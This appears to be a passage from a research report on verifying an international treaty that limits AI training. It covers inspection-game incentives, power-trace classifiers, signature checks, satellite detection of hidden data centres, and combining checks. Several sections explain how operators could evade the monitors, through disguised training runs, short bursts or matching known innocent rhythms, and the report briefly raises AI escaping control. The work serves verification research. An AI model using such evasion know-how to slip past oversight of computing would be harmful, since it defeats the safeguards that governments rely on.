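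If the violator knew which month the inspector would come, it would cheat in the other. So the inspector must be unpredictable, and its best strategy is to come in the first month with probability 1/3. The violator also cheats in the first month with probability 1/3. If it waits, it cheats in the second month only if the inspection has been used up.

The inspected month contains a violation 1 time in 9, and the uninspected month 4 times in 9. An inspector who took the inspected month as typical would underestimate cheating in the other month by a factor of four, even though the inspection never makes a mistake.

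A slightly different game includes false positives. A detector watches every site each month and flags 90% of violations and 5% of innocent sites, as in the first example of this report. The verifier chooses which flags to investigate, and an investigation always correctly determines whether the site is in violation. An operator gets 0 for complying, gains 1 from an undiscovered violation and loses 3 if caught. The verifier loses 1 for each investigation and gains 20 for each violation it stops.

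An operator who gains 1 from an uncaught violation and loses 3 from a caught one breaks even when the chance of being caught is 1/4. The detector flags 90% of violations, so the verifier must investigate about 28% of flags to catch that share. The verifier breaks even on an investigation when precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 5%.

Neither side can do better by moving away from this point. If flags were right more often than 5% of the time, the verifier would investigate them all, and cheating would stop paying. If they were right less often, the verifier would stop investigating, and cheating would pay again. The base rate therefore settles where Bayes' theorem gives a precision of 5%. Odds of 1 to 19 after a flag, divided by the likelihood ratio of 18, give odds of 1 to 342 beforehand, so 1 site in 343 is in violation. The same calculation for a worse and a better detector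 gives:

| Detection rate | False-positive rate | Sites in violation | Flags investigated | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 1 in 191 | 50% | 5% |
| 90% | 5% | 1 in 343 | 28% | 5% |
| 99% | 1% | 1 in 1,882 | 25% | 5% |

The best detector in the table is ten times more informative than the worst. It leads to fewer violations, but its flags are no more likely to be correct. If investigations cost less, precision would fall. At a cost of 0.2 instead of 1, the verifier would keep investigating until only 1 flag in 100 was correct.

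*Inspection Games* (2002), a survey by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, describes how an inspector can do better by announcing a policy in advance and being bound by it. If the verifier in this game commits to investigating a random 30% of flags, a violator has a 27% chance of being caught. That is just over the break-even point, so no operator who reasons this way will cheat. Every flag is then false, and precision is zero even though the system has deterred all cheating. The commitment is hard to keep, because after years of investigating innocent sites a government will be tempted to save the money.

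Real operators would differ in how much they gain from cheating, so a better detector would deter some but not others. Suppose that a verifier monitors 10,000 sites, 100 of them in violation, and investigates every flag. Its detector has a false-positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 20%, so it flags about 20 violating sites and 99 compliant ones, a precision of 17%. If the detection rate rises to 90% and all but five of the violators stop, it flags four or five violating sites and 100 compliant ones, a precision of about 4%. An official who saw only the flags might conclude that the new detector was worse.

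These games simplify by assuming that operators know the odds and calculate correctly, and that an investigation does not harm an innocent operator. If verifiers sometimes punished the innocent, complying would be less attractive and deterrence would weaken.

### Would a state cheat?

The break-even rule in the second game also applies to other gains and losses. A violation is worthwhile on average unless the chance of being caught is at least the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. If the gain and loss are equal, a 50% chance of being caught is enough to deter. If the gain is nine times the loss, the chance must be at least 90%, and if it is 99 times the loss, at least 99%.

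People who expect determined cheating think the gain would be enormous. A state that secretly built superintelligent AI might win a lasting advantage over every rival, and few punishments would outweigh that. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, accepts that if a lead in AI were that decisive, the leading state would have little reason even to join a monitoring agreement. Fear of the technology may not remove the incentive to cheat, because two frightened governments would agree on a lower ceiling, but each could still gain by going slightly above it.

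Those who expect deterrence to hold reason from the conditions under which governments would sign such a treaty. Governments that had agreed to give up so much would presumably believe that advanced AI might escape control, in which case a secret project could destroy the country running it as easily as its rival. Discovery might also lead to a military strike. The project would be slow, too. Larsen's best guess is that a tenfold cut in computing power makes an AI takeoff six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. In the Plan A scenario, a covert project of 500,000 H100-equivalents has about 1/200 of the computing power otherwise available for AI research. If the same relationship held over the whole range, the project would progress about 60 times more slowly.

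The weak point in that calculation is the assumption that chips remain the bottleneck. Plan A makes research public, so a covert project would benefit from everybody else's ideas. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one commenter considered an alternative in which only the American and Chinese governments shared the research. If someone then found an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence, the commenter argued, either government could use it in secret. Such a discovery would increase the gain from cheating while making it harder to detect.

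Nuclear history gives the optimists some support, since most states kept their promises and strong inspections found the known violators. But a state could rarely expect permanent dominance from building one more bomb. Chip smuggling supports the pessimists, though most smugglers were private dealers seeking profit, and they faced no threat comparable to an air strike. A government deciding whether to build superintelligence in secret would have different motives and fears from either group.

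Negotiators had the same argument over a ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists in the early 1960s couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so a ban would need on-site inspections. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley regards both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. Opponents of a complete ban stressed that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavern, while supporters stressed how hard that would be and the consequences of being caught.

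Because the treaty has only two main parties, governments have no set of similar treaties from which to estimate how often a signatory cheats. Each government has to choose its own starting probability, and two officials whose starting estimates differ widely can still disagree after seeing the same flag.

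## How accurate are the detectors that exist?

When two officials disagree, how much a flag should change their minds depends on the detector's error rates. Researchers have measured those rates on chips they could watch directly, usually one chip or server at a time, but they have measured very little for hidden sites.

### Why training leaves a trace

A language model processes text in pieces called tokens. In the forward pass, a chip runs each token through the model's layers, multiplying by the stored weights, to produce a prediction. Answering a question, called inference, uses only this pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how much each weight contributed to the prediction's error, and an update, which changes the weights slightly to reduce that error. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training needs about three times as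 much energy as inference for the same number of tokens. Rahman and Tajdari argue that no operator can avoid this extra energy use without giving up the training itself.

A verifier can't identify training by looking for chips that draw triple the power, because a power meter doesn't measure how many tokens a chip processes. A chip drawing 600 watts could be training on one million tokens or, in the same time, answering questions with three million. Detectors rely instead on how the power rises and falls. A large training run repeats one cycle, typically about once a second. All the chips work hard through the forward and backward passes, then draw less power while they exchange results. The speed of the update that follows depends mainly on how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory, so much of the arithmetic hardware is idle. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification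 with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that this lower-power phase helped most in recognising training.

Inference uses power in a different pattern from training. During prefill, when the model reads a question, the arithmetic hardware stays busy. During decode, when the model writes the answer one token at a time, the hardware mostly waits on memory. A server with many customers mixes the two as requests arrive, so its power use fluctuates without a regular rhythm. Prefill is more like training than decode is, because it is a long forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari cite measurements from Microsoft's Azure data centres that found consistent differences between the power patterns of training and inference, so the differences also appear outside the laboratory.

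### Detectors that look for training

Detectors are usually classifiers. Researchers record many workloads of known types, fit software to tell them apart, and flag any new recording that resembles their examples of AI training.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier has a 98.9% detection rate and a 3.06% false-positive rate per 30-second window. It uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, none of which reveals anything about the AI model or its data. The researchers sampled these readings once a second through 1,404 runs, totalling about 117 chip-hours, on nine GPU models ranging from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. The classifier is a random forest, in which 400 decision trees vote on each window. It judged 98.2% of windows correctly in runs not used to train it, and five-second windows worked almost as well as 30-second ones.

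The classifier also worked well on unfamiliar hardware. When Rahman and Tajdari left one GPU model out of the fitting and tested on it, accuracy on ordinary workloads was always at least 99.4%. Unfamiliar workloads were harder to classify. An early version, fitted to every ordinary workload except one and then tested on that one, averaged 97.6% accuracy.

The false-positive rate is an average over between 50 and 60 kinds of innocent work that the researchers chose, including chatbots, speech recognition, physics simulations, cryptocurrency mining and idle chips. If most of the false flags came from two or three of these, the rate would be much higher at a data centre that ran mainly those jobs and lower at one that never ran them. The detection rate is also an average, taken over 867 training runs. Operators tried to disguise 421 of them, but the classifier's training data usually included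 other runs with the same disguise.

All of this holds only if the readings are genuine. They come from the chip itself, through software that its operator may control, so a verifier would need hardware that stops the operator from forging them. According to Rahman and Tajdari, this hardware must protect the readings inside the chip, sign them before they leave, and prevent anyone from swapping the monitoring software. It does not yet exist in a form that a verifier could rely on.

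Gargiulo and Kulp avoided this problem by measuring from outside, with a probe clamped around the cables powering a single H200. They recorded the changing current 10 million times a second, for five seconds at a time. The 930 recordings cover 17 publicly available language models, each doing inference and three kinds of training, and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. The classifier sorted each recording into training, inference or other work, and was right 97% of the time on language models it had not been trained on. Keeping only one reading in 256 made little difference, so a cheaper sensor might do.

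The 97% figure implies about 28 errors in 930 recordings, 420 of which were innocent. The false-positive rate could therefore be anywhere from zero, if none of the errors were innocent recordings labelled as training, to nearly 7%, if all of them were. Gargiulo and Kulp also report a score that weights the three categories equally, and it is lower, at 0.955 out of 1. This suggests that the classifier did worse on the smaller categories. The smallest was inference, the work most likely to fill a licensed data centre.

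The test was also slightly easier than real monitoring would be, because every recording of training contained at least one complete weight update, the event that reveals training. A verifier can't choose when updates happen, so a five-second window might capture only part of one.

Detection rates fall when operators know how a detector works. Rahman and Tajdari report rates as low as 43% for a disguise missing from their final classifier's training examples.

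### A detector that looks for departures from the declaration

The second design needs no examples of training. The verifier records the operator's declared work, fits a model of what that work normally looks like, and flags anything that doesn't match. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* calls this a signature check and tests it on one H200, using the same kind of external probe as Gargiulo and Kulp.

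The declared work consisted of prefill, decode and idle time for one small language model with 168 million weights. Software repeatedly split recordings of this work at random and scored each new five-second window by how few splits it took to separate it from the rest. Unusual windows take fewer splits, so they score higher. The threshold was set using a second set of recordings, so that 5% of declared windows would score above it.

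On the test day, the chip ran 192 episodes of training during its declared inference, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes. The monitor caught all 188 that remained after excluding four that the recording cut short. The median delay was three seconds.

Catching 188 out of 188 episodes would normally rule out a miss rate above 1.6% at 95% confidence, but the evidence here is somewhat weaker. An alarm was already sounding when 47 of the episodes began, so only 141 set off a new one. The episodes also all happened on one day, on one chip, with one small model, so a blind spot that affected one could have affected many.

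Error rates on declared work were low but varied from day to day. On the test day, the monitor flagged 0.6% of decode windows and 0.1% of idle windows, but it flagged 9% of idle windows from the following day. Some of the following day's windows were bound to exceed the threshold, because it was set using that day's recordings. Nearly all of those that did were idle, so even an idle chip looked different from one day to the next. When the verifier's sample of normal work was a few minutes of decode from a single run, the check flagged 29% of decode on other days. A usable sample would have to cover at least several days.

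### What a flag means under each design

The same test day allows a direct comparison, because the experiment also ran a classifier that had been fitted on the same chip with labelled examples of training:

| Work on the test day | Signature check | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 188 episodes of training | All caught | All caught |
| 0.475 hours of declared decode | No alarms | 3 alarms |
| 8.35 hours of declared idle | 1 alarm | No alarms |
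| 0.95 hours of undeclared work unrelated to AI | In alarm 99.8% of the time | No alarms |

Both designs caught the training, and there were too few alarms on declared work to distinguish them. The last row shows that they differ in what a flag means. A flag from the classifier means that the work resembles training, while one from the signature check means only that the work is undeclared. A higher signature-check score does not make training more likely, because hidden training, open training and work unrelated to AI all scored in the same narrow band.

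The alarms in the last row are correct if the agreement requires operators to declare every job, because undeclared physics simulations are then a breach. They are all false positives if the agreement bans only training. Suppose that in one month, one site in 10,000 hides a training run and ten others run harmless jobs that somebody forgot to declare. A signature check with no measurement error would flag all eleven, so its precision as a detector of training would be 9%.

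A classifier's flag is closer to an accusation, but it can be wrong in ways the verifier does not expect. Gargiulo and Kulp published two versions of their classifier, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* tests both on its own recordings. The version strengthened against disguise labelled 100% of the innocent prefill windows as training. The other labelled 2.4% of them as training, but missed one of the hidden training runs completely. This was a harsh test, because the paper's recordings differed from Gargiulo and Kulp's in sampling rate and filtering. But a verifier would face similar differences, and could not have told from either classifier which result to expect. If prefill filled a tenth of the windows at an innocent data centre, mislabelling it as the strengthened version did would produce a false-positive rate of at least 10%.

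A flag doesn't prove that a model changed. The signature check flagged a run that calculated weight updates but discarded them all, leaving the model unchanged.

A classifier needs examples of every kind of innocent work it might meet, and it must work on the site's chips as well as the laboratory's. A signature check avoids the second problem by taking its reference from the operator's own chips. But the operator controls those chips while the verifier records them, and a flawed reference can make the monitor miss prohibited work with no outward sign that anything is wrong. The check also takes more work as the operator declares more kinds of job, and a commercial data centre might have to declare hundreds. When the experiment left prefill out of the reference, the monitor flagged all of it.

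### From one chip to a data centre

A verifier might prefer one meter on a building's power supply to a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that uses such a meter and tests it on simulated data.

Their detector looks for the once-a-second beat in power use that training produces. This beat drifts because every training step waits for the slowest chip, and chips slow down when they overheat or when network links get congested. The software cuts five minutes of power readings into overlapping 16-second frames. For each frame, it measures how far the fluctuation at each frequency exceeds the typical level. It then searches for the path through the frames with the highest score, which is the total excess along the path minus a penalty for every jump in frequency. Training scores high even when its beat drifts,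 because the path can follow the drift. Ordinary inference scores lower because its fluctuations don't stay near any one frequency for long.

With the threshold set to give false alarms in 1% of five-minute windows, the tracker caught every simulated run when the beat drifted moderately and 96% of runs when it drifted the most. The detection rate of a simpler test for a fixed frequency fell from 98% to 23% under moderate drift. An ordinary meter is sufficient if it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second.

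Kimpson and colleagues set the 1% false-alarm rate themselves, and it would hold at a real site only if innocent work there resembled their simulation. They took the training half of the simulation from an earlier model based on published measurements, but they built the inference half themselves and have not checked it against recordings. Some real inference has a regular rhythm. Servers that only read prompts may repeat the same step in unison, as may servers that process large batches of stored questions overnight. On a real A100, an older Nvidia chip, the power-control circuit produced its own rhythm whenever the load varied. Any of these could set off the alarm constantly.

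Even with a false-alarm rate of 1% per window, an innocent data centre would produce about three false alarms a day, since a day contains 288 windows. Kimpson and colleagues also tested a rule that adds up evidence across windows and raises an alarm once the total passes a threshold. It gave 3 false alarms in 2,000 simulated innocent days. It flagged 44% of training runs within an hour and 87% within a day when the runs used the most effective disguise the team tried.

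Detection also depends on the size of the run. In the main simulation, the forbidden run accounts for 90% of the AI work's peak power, and the tracker still caught runs that accounted for 20%. The other jobs include four small training runs of about 1.25% each. These runs also appear in the innocent cases used to set the threshold, so the tracker is calibrated to ignore them. A month-long run at the limit of MIRI's draft treaty would take up less than 1% of a site with 100,000 chips, making it smaller than those runs.

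No published test covers a working data centre with paying customers. Detection may get easier in some ways at that scale. Rahman and Tajdari tested servers with up to eight chips and caught at least 99.6% of training that used several chips at once, because the traffic between chips gives extra clues. Kimpson and colleagues expect the beat of a synchronised run to grow in proportion to the number of chips, while the noise from separate power controllers grows only with its square root. If so, the ratio of beat to noise would be 100 times higher for a run on 10,000 chips than for a run on one.

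The variety of innocent work would grow as well, and the experiments have barely sampled it. Rahman and Tajdari's recordings, Gargiulo and Kulp's and those from the signature check total about 142 chip-hours. A data centre with 100,000 chips does that much work in about five seconds. All the recordings come from Nvidia chips, but Google and Huawei also make AI chips. None lasted long enough to show how months of software updates, repairs and ageing parts affect the false-positive rate. If violations are rare, a detector would need a false-positive rate below roughly 1 in 10,000. To show that it meets that standard, researchers would need about 30,000 independent innocent cases with no false flags.

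### How much computing, rather than what kind

MIRI's draft limits the number of operations in a training run, so an enforcer would sometimes need to know how much computing took place as well as what type it was. An enforcer could meter electricity, but the same total energy is compatible with very different amounts of computing, because the energy used per operation varies. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements on an A100 ranging from 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule per operation, depending mostly on the precision of the numbers and partly on their values.

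They turned this into a limit on how much hidden work a verifier would fail to notice. The verifier has to accept any energy total that honest work could explain. If declared work uses a share *h* of the chip's capacity and could honestly cost between *r*₁ and *r*₂ per operation, while hidden work costs at least *r*₃, then:

hidden work ≤ *h* × (*r*₂ − *r*₁) / *r*₃ + an allowance for idle power

Suppose the verifier has confirmed the number format of the declared work. The measured values are then 1.10, 2.19 and 0.51. With *h* at 42%, the first term comes to 0.90. Idle power adds 0.26, since a chip draws more just after heavy work than when cold and the meter can't tell which state it is in. The limit is then 1.16, so a meter could fail to reveal hidden work equal to 116% of everything the chip could do in the declared format. (The figure can exceed 100% because chips run simpler number formats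 faster.)

This worst case may be out of reach in practice. When Kimpson and colleagues tried to do extra work while matching the energy of an honest run, they managed 41% more. The true limit for this chip lies between the two figures, and even at 41%, energy measurements would be useless for enforcing a ceiling on operations.

The limit falls when the verifier has more information. If the verifier can re-run the declared work on its own chips, the limit is 34%. If hidden work must also resemble a real language model that the researchers measured, the limit is about 7%, and if the verifier also knows that the chip was warm throughout, it is 5.9%. But re-running the work helps only if the verifier knows the clock speed of the operator's chip; otherwise the limit stays near 100%. No method of checking the clock speed is ready for use.

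The researchers do not extend the calculation to a whole facility. If the best figure, 5.9%, applied to a data centre with 100,000 chips, it would leave room for about six training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP each month. Power readings are much better at showing that training is happening than at showing how much, and verifying a treaty that sets its limits in operations requires knowing both.

All of these methods rely on a sensor that the operator can't tamper with. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) addresses a harder situation, in which the verifier trusts neither the chip nor the computer that controls it. The verifier sends the chip a fresh puzzle at intervals and times the answer, which should be late if the chip is busy with something else. The puzzles are a brute-force search, a chain of calculations that can't be done in parallel,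 and a large matrix multiplication, the operation that dominates AI work. A fourth test checks whether data is actually stored in the chip's own memory.

A late answer shows that the chip was busy but not what it was running, which could have been a forbidden training job, a permitted one or a customer's video. Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as heuristic indicators and do not claim that they are proof. The method might help confirm an operator's declaration that chips are idle or fully committed to approved work, since any other use would break the declaration.

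### Finding sites that nobody has declared

None of this helps with a building that the verifier doesn't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reviewed the ways of finding such buildings and asked how small a site each method could detect.

Satellite imaging is the only method with anything like a measured detection rate. Koopmanschap and Barten report on a classifier, built by Joshua Clymer, that picks out data centres in satellite images. It found every site in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts, the demand of about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. The owners were presumably not hiding any of these sites. Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many ordinary buildings the classifier flagged, so its precision is unknown, and they caution that the 10-megawatt boundary rests on this one analysis.

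The cut-off makes physical sense, because what gives a data centre away from above is mainly its cooling equipment. The last column below uses the working speed assumed earlier for an H100:

| H100s | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water chillers | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | 29 days |
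| 100 | 0.1 MW | Units like ordinary air conditioning | 290 days |

In a month, a site in the middle row could finish a run at the limit set in MIRI's draft, and the classifier missed everything in the range that includes this site. A looser limit, such as 10²⁶ FLOP, is easier to police because the same site would need about eight years to reach it.

Even the clearest visual clue, a cooling tower on a small building, would produce many false positives. A site with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A tower on such a building is therefore suspicious, but 3% is still 30,000 innocent buildings in every million. An analyst would need finer distinctions, such as whether the cooling equipment is a tall array on the ground or a small unit on the roof.

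Epoch AI finds data centres by looking in satellite images for cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations, and by searching permits and other documents for addresses. Its public catalogue, *AI Data Centers*, covered 75 sites in August 2026. Koopmanschap and Barten calculated that sites Epoch had identified held 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. This is not a detection rate, because Epoch concentrated on the largest sites and did not try to find everything. Epoch also acknowledges, in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that some sites are so obscure that no public source mentions them, and that the many data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold significant computing power.

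Electricity records would reveal any large, steady load, but many innocent sites have one. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and a count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States that average 75 megawatts each. Flagging every large, steady load to find one hidden site would therefore catch at least 470 innocent ones, before counting smelters, paper mills and chip factories. The verifier could rule out most of these quickly because their business is well known. At 0.1 megawatts, ruling sites out this way would be impossible, because millions of commercial customers ordinarily use that much power. The records also belong to utilities in the country under suspicion, and those utilities might not hand them over.

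Supply-chain tracing tracks chips rather than buildings. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch could attribute 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to a particular company. They expect further work would trace most of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and a government that hid its own chips could list a respectable company as their owner.

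Nobody has measured error rates for electricity records, supply-chain tracing or human sources. Nobody has hidden a known number of AI sites and counted how many these methods found, or how many innocent sites they flagged. The detection rate that Epoch used for chip smuggling was a guess. Whistleblowers and spies may well be the best hope of finding a small site, but small sites employ fewer people who could talk.

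Deliberate concealment makes all of these methods less reliable, but nobody has measured by how much. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a site with 100,000 H100s would be difficult to hide, but that nobody could be fully confident that no such site exists.

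## Can repeated and combined checks bring the errors down?

No published detector comes close to a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, but a verifier doesn't have to act on a single reading. It can watch the same chips for longer, add a different sensor, inspect a sample of the hardware or question the staff. How much this helps depends mainly on whether the checks go wrong at the same sites.

### Multiplying the evidence

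A flag multiplies the odds of a violation by the detector's likelihood ratio. If a second, independent check also flags the site, it multiplies the odds again:

odds after both flags = odds before × first likelihood ratio × second likelihood ratio

Suppose 10 of 10,000 sites are violating the ban. The first check flags 99% of violating sites and 3% of innocent ones, a likelihood ratio of 33. The verifier then applies a second check to the flagged sites. This check flags 90% of violating sites and 1% of innocent ones, a likelihood ratio of 90.

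| Sites still under suspicion | Violating | Innocent | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 10 | 9,990 | 0.1% |
| After the first check | 9.9 | 300 | 3% |
| After the second check | 8.9 | 3 | 75% |

The combined likelihood ratio is 2,970, which turns odds of 1 to 999 into about 3 to 1. Only 3 innocent sites in 10,000 fail both checks, although each check alone flags at least 1 in 100 of them.

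Testing in series also saves work. The verifier runs the second check at 310 sites instead of 10,000, and the error rates are the same as if it had run both checks everywhere. Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou (2025) show this for medical tests in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*. Reversing the order would not change the final result, but the verifier would then run the second check 10,000 times and the first only 109 times, so it makes sense to start with the cheaper check. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* describes this practice in HIV testing, where clinics start with a sensitive test and keep a more specific, sometimes more expensive test for people who test positive. At a data centre, the verifier could start with a power meter and then re-run the operator's declared work.

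The weakness of this arrangement is that the second check can't catch what the first one misses. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence*, point out that a patient whom the first test wrongly clears never takes the second. Similarly, inspectors would never question an operator who fooled the power meter.

### Mistakes with a common cause

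The multiplication works only if an innocent site that fails the first check is no more likely than any other innocent site to fail the second. Likewise, a violator that passes the first check must be no more likely than other violators to pass the second. Böttcher and colleagues note that medical researchers commonly assume this because it simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers rarely report how far their tests' errors overlap.

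Suppose instead that half of the 300 false flags come from an unusual but lawful kind of work that triggers both checks. All 150 of those sites fail the second check, along with one or two of the others. About 151 innocent sites and 9 violating ones have then failed both checks, so precision is under 6% instead of 75%. Among sites that failed the first check, the second check's likelihood ratio is below 2 instead of 90. Readers could not tell this from the published false-positive rate if the researchers had measured that 1% on sites that never ran the unusual work.

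If 1% is the true average over all innocent sites, including the unusual ones, then no more than 1% of innocent sites can fail both checks. That is 100 sites, so precision would be at least 8%. Böttcher and colleagues use bounds of this kind when they don't know how two tests depend on each other.

Even a weak connection matters. If *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the two false-positive rates and *r* is the correlation between the checks' errors on innocent sites, the share of innocent sites that fail both is:

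*f*₁*f*₂ + *r* × √[*f*₁(1 − *f*₁) × *f*₂(1 − *f*₂)]

If the two checks' errors are uncorrelated, 3 of the 9,990 innocent sites fail both checks. With a correlation of only 0.1, 20 fail both and precision is 31%. The product of two small false-positive rates is so tiny that even a slight tendency to err together adds more false positives than independent errors would produce.

Published experiments have found one lawful job that could fool two detectors of different design. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, prefill set off both a classifier built to recognise training and a signature check that had no sample of prefill. A verifier who treated those two flags as independent would greatly overestimate the evidence of a violation. Large batches of stored questions could also cause false alarms in any pair of sensors that measure power. A clerical error in the operator's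 declaration could make an honest operator fail both a signature check and a re-run, because both compare the chips' activity with the declaration.

Kimpson and colleagues suggest a remedy from astronomy. Researchers searching for gravitational waves keep a catalogue of signals that their own instruments produce, and discard any candidate that matches one. A verifier could similarly keep a list of rhythms with innocent causes for each data centre, but an operator who knew the list could adjust a prohibited run to match an entry.

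Checks are safer to combine when they fail for unrelated reasons. One candidate, which Scher and Thiergart consider especially promising, is a cap on the data that can enter or leave a group of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast internal links but an external link with only enough capacity for the text of questions and answers. Those chips could serve customers but could not efficiently join a large training run spread over many groups. Confirming that the cap was in place would give an inspector evidence that did not depend on how the chips' power use rose and fell.

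Researchers also have to measure whether the two checks err independently. To show that no more than 3 innocent sites in 10,000 fail both checks, they would have to put about 10,000 innocent sites through both and find none that failed both. Measuring each check's error rate separately and multiplying the rates would take far fewer sites, but that method assumes the errors are independent.

### Must every check agree, or is one enough?

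The two-stage example required both checks to agree before the verifier treated a site as suspect. It could instead act on a flag from either one. With independent errors, the same 10,000 sites give these results:

| Rule | Violators missed (of 10) | Innocent sites flagged (of 9,990) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 0.1 | 300 | 3% |
| Second check alone | 1 | 100 | 8% |
| Both must flag | 1.1 | 3 | 75% |
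| Either may flag | 0.01 | 397 | 2.5% |

Requiring all checks to agree flags fewer innocent operators but misses more violations, while acting on any single flag has the opposite effect. With three checks, requiring any two to agree can reduce both errors. If each check independently detects 90% of violations and flags 1% of innocent sites, this rule detects 97% of violations and flags 0.03% of innocent sites.

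The choice of rule matters more when violators are trying to hide. If both checks must agree, an operator only has to fool whichever is easier to fool. Suppose a disguise cuts the first check's detection rate from 99% to 43%, the lowest figure Rahman and Tajdari measured for their classifier, and leaves the second check unaffected. Requiring agreement would then catch 39% of violators, while acting on either flag would still catch 94%. Acting on either flag fails badly only if the same disguise works against both checks.

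Timing can also make accurate checks disagree. Böttcher and colleagues give the example of two Covid tests, one for the virus and one for antibodies. Antibodies can take weeks to appear, and the virus may be gone by then, so a clinic that required both tests to be positive could miss people at either stage. Similarly, a power meter detects training as it happens, but an inspection of stored records may find traces of it only later. A verifier who wanted both kinds of evidence would have to allow for the delay between them.

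### Watching for longer

The simplest way to get more evidence is to keep the same sensor running. A persistence rule raises an alarm only when several windows close together are flagged. If each window has a 1% chance of a false flag and a 90% chance of detecting training, and the windows are independent, a rule requiring three flags out of five has a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 and a detection rate of 99%.

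Real windows are not independent. The monitor in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* uses the three-in-five rule, but its windows last five seconds and a new one starts every second. A momentary disturbance therefore falls inside five windows in a row and can set off the alarm by itself. On the test day, the rule produced one alarm during idle time. If the few idle windows the monitor flagged had been scattered at random, the expected number would have been about 0.0003. A single alarm is weak evidence, but it suggests that false flags come in clusters, which a persistence rule does little to suppress.

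The choice of rule made little difference in that experiment. Every rule from two flags in three to five in five caught all 188 hidden training episodes, with at most six false alarms during the day's declared work. But each extra flag delays the alarm. A delay of a few seconds hardly matters, but a building's power meter has five-minute windows, so three flags take at least 15 minutes. An operator who knew the rule could also try to train in bursts too short to trigger it.

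Sequential testing takes into account how suspicious each window is, not just whether it passes a threshold. The version that Kimpson and colleagues tested on simulated data centres compares each five-minute window with 5,000 innocent ones. If a share *p* of those scored at least as high, the software multiplies a running total by 1/(2√*p*). An ordinary window with *p* = 0.5 multiplies the total by 0.7, and a suspicious one with *p* = 0.01 multiplies it by 5. The alarm sounds when the total passes 1,000, which takes five windows at *p* = 0.01, or 25 minutes.

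The multiplier averages 1 over innocent windows, so the total at an innocent site does not tend to grow. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, there is at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that the total will ever reach 1,000, however long the verifier watches. Under a simple alarm rule, by contrast, every innocent chip eventually sets off an alarm.

The guarantee holds only if the site's lawful work resembles the 5,000 innocent windows. If a company ran overnight batches that typically scored *p* = 0.1, each window would multiply the total by 1.6 and the alarm would sound within 80 minutes. Watching for longer makes this worse, because the same mismatch raises the total every five minutes.

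Repeating the test for longer doesn't always catch violators either. Kimpson and colleagues disguised training runs by varying how much work the chips did in each step. Under one form of the disguise, the test flagged 68% of runs within an hour and all of them within six. Under the most effective form, it flagged 75% within six hours, and some runs were still undetected after a day. For 25 of those 200 runs, the evidence did not grow on average, so the test would probably never have flagged them. A run's basic rhythm stays the same all day, and if it happens to suit the disguise, later windows of data are no more revealing than earlier ones. In a small training experiment, however, the disguise required 93% more computing to reach the same result.

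The acceptable delay depends on the limit in the treaty. At the working speed assumed earlier, a site with 100,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours, or 13 if the disguise nearly doubled the work. With a delay of several hours, most alarms would come in time to interrupt such a run, but some would come after it had finished. A run lasting months could still be stopped after a week's delay.

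### Inspecting a sample of chips

A verifier that can't examine every chip can examine a random sample. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that each AI chip save a fingerprint of the model in its memory at random moments. The operator would have to produce training records that account for every fingerprint. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips to read the logs and look for tampering, and would need to find only one incriminating chip to expose a whole training run.

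If a share *q* of the chips took part in the run, each chip drawn at random has a probability of 1 − *q* of being uninvolved. The chance that a sample of *s* chips includes at least one offender is therefore:

1 − (1 − *q*)^*s*

If a forbidden run uses 1,000 of an operator's 100,000 chips, *q* is 1%. Inspecting 100 chips then gives a 63% chance of catching the run, and inspecting 230 gives a 90% chance. However, a chip that took part might not have saved a fingerprint at the right time. Shavit assumes each chip saves one every ten days on average, which gives it a 95% chance of saving at least one in a month. The sample needed for a 90% chance of catching the run then rises from 230 chips to 242.

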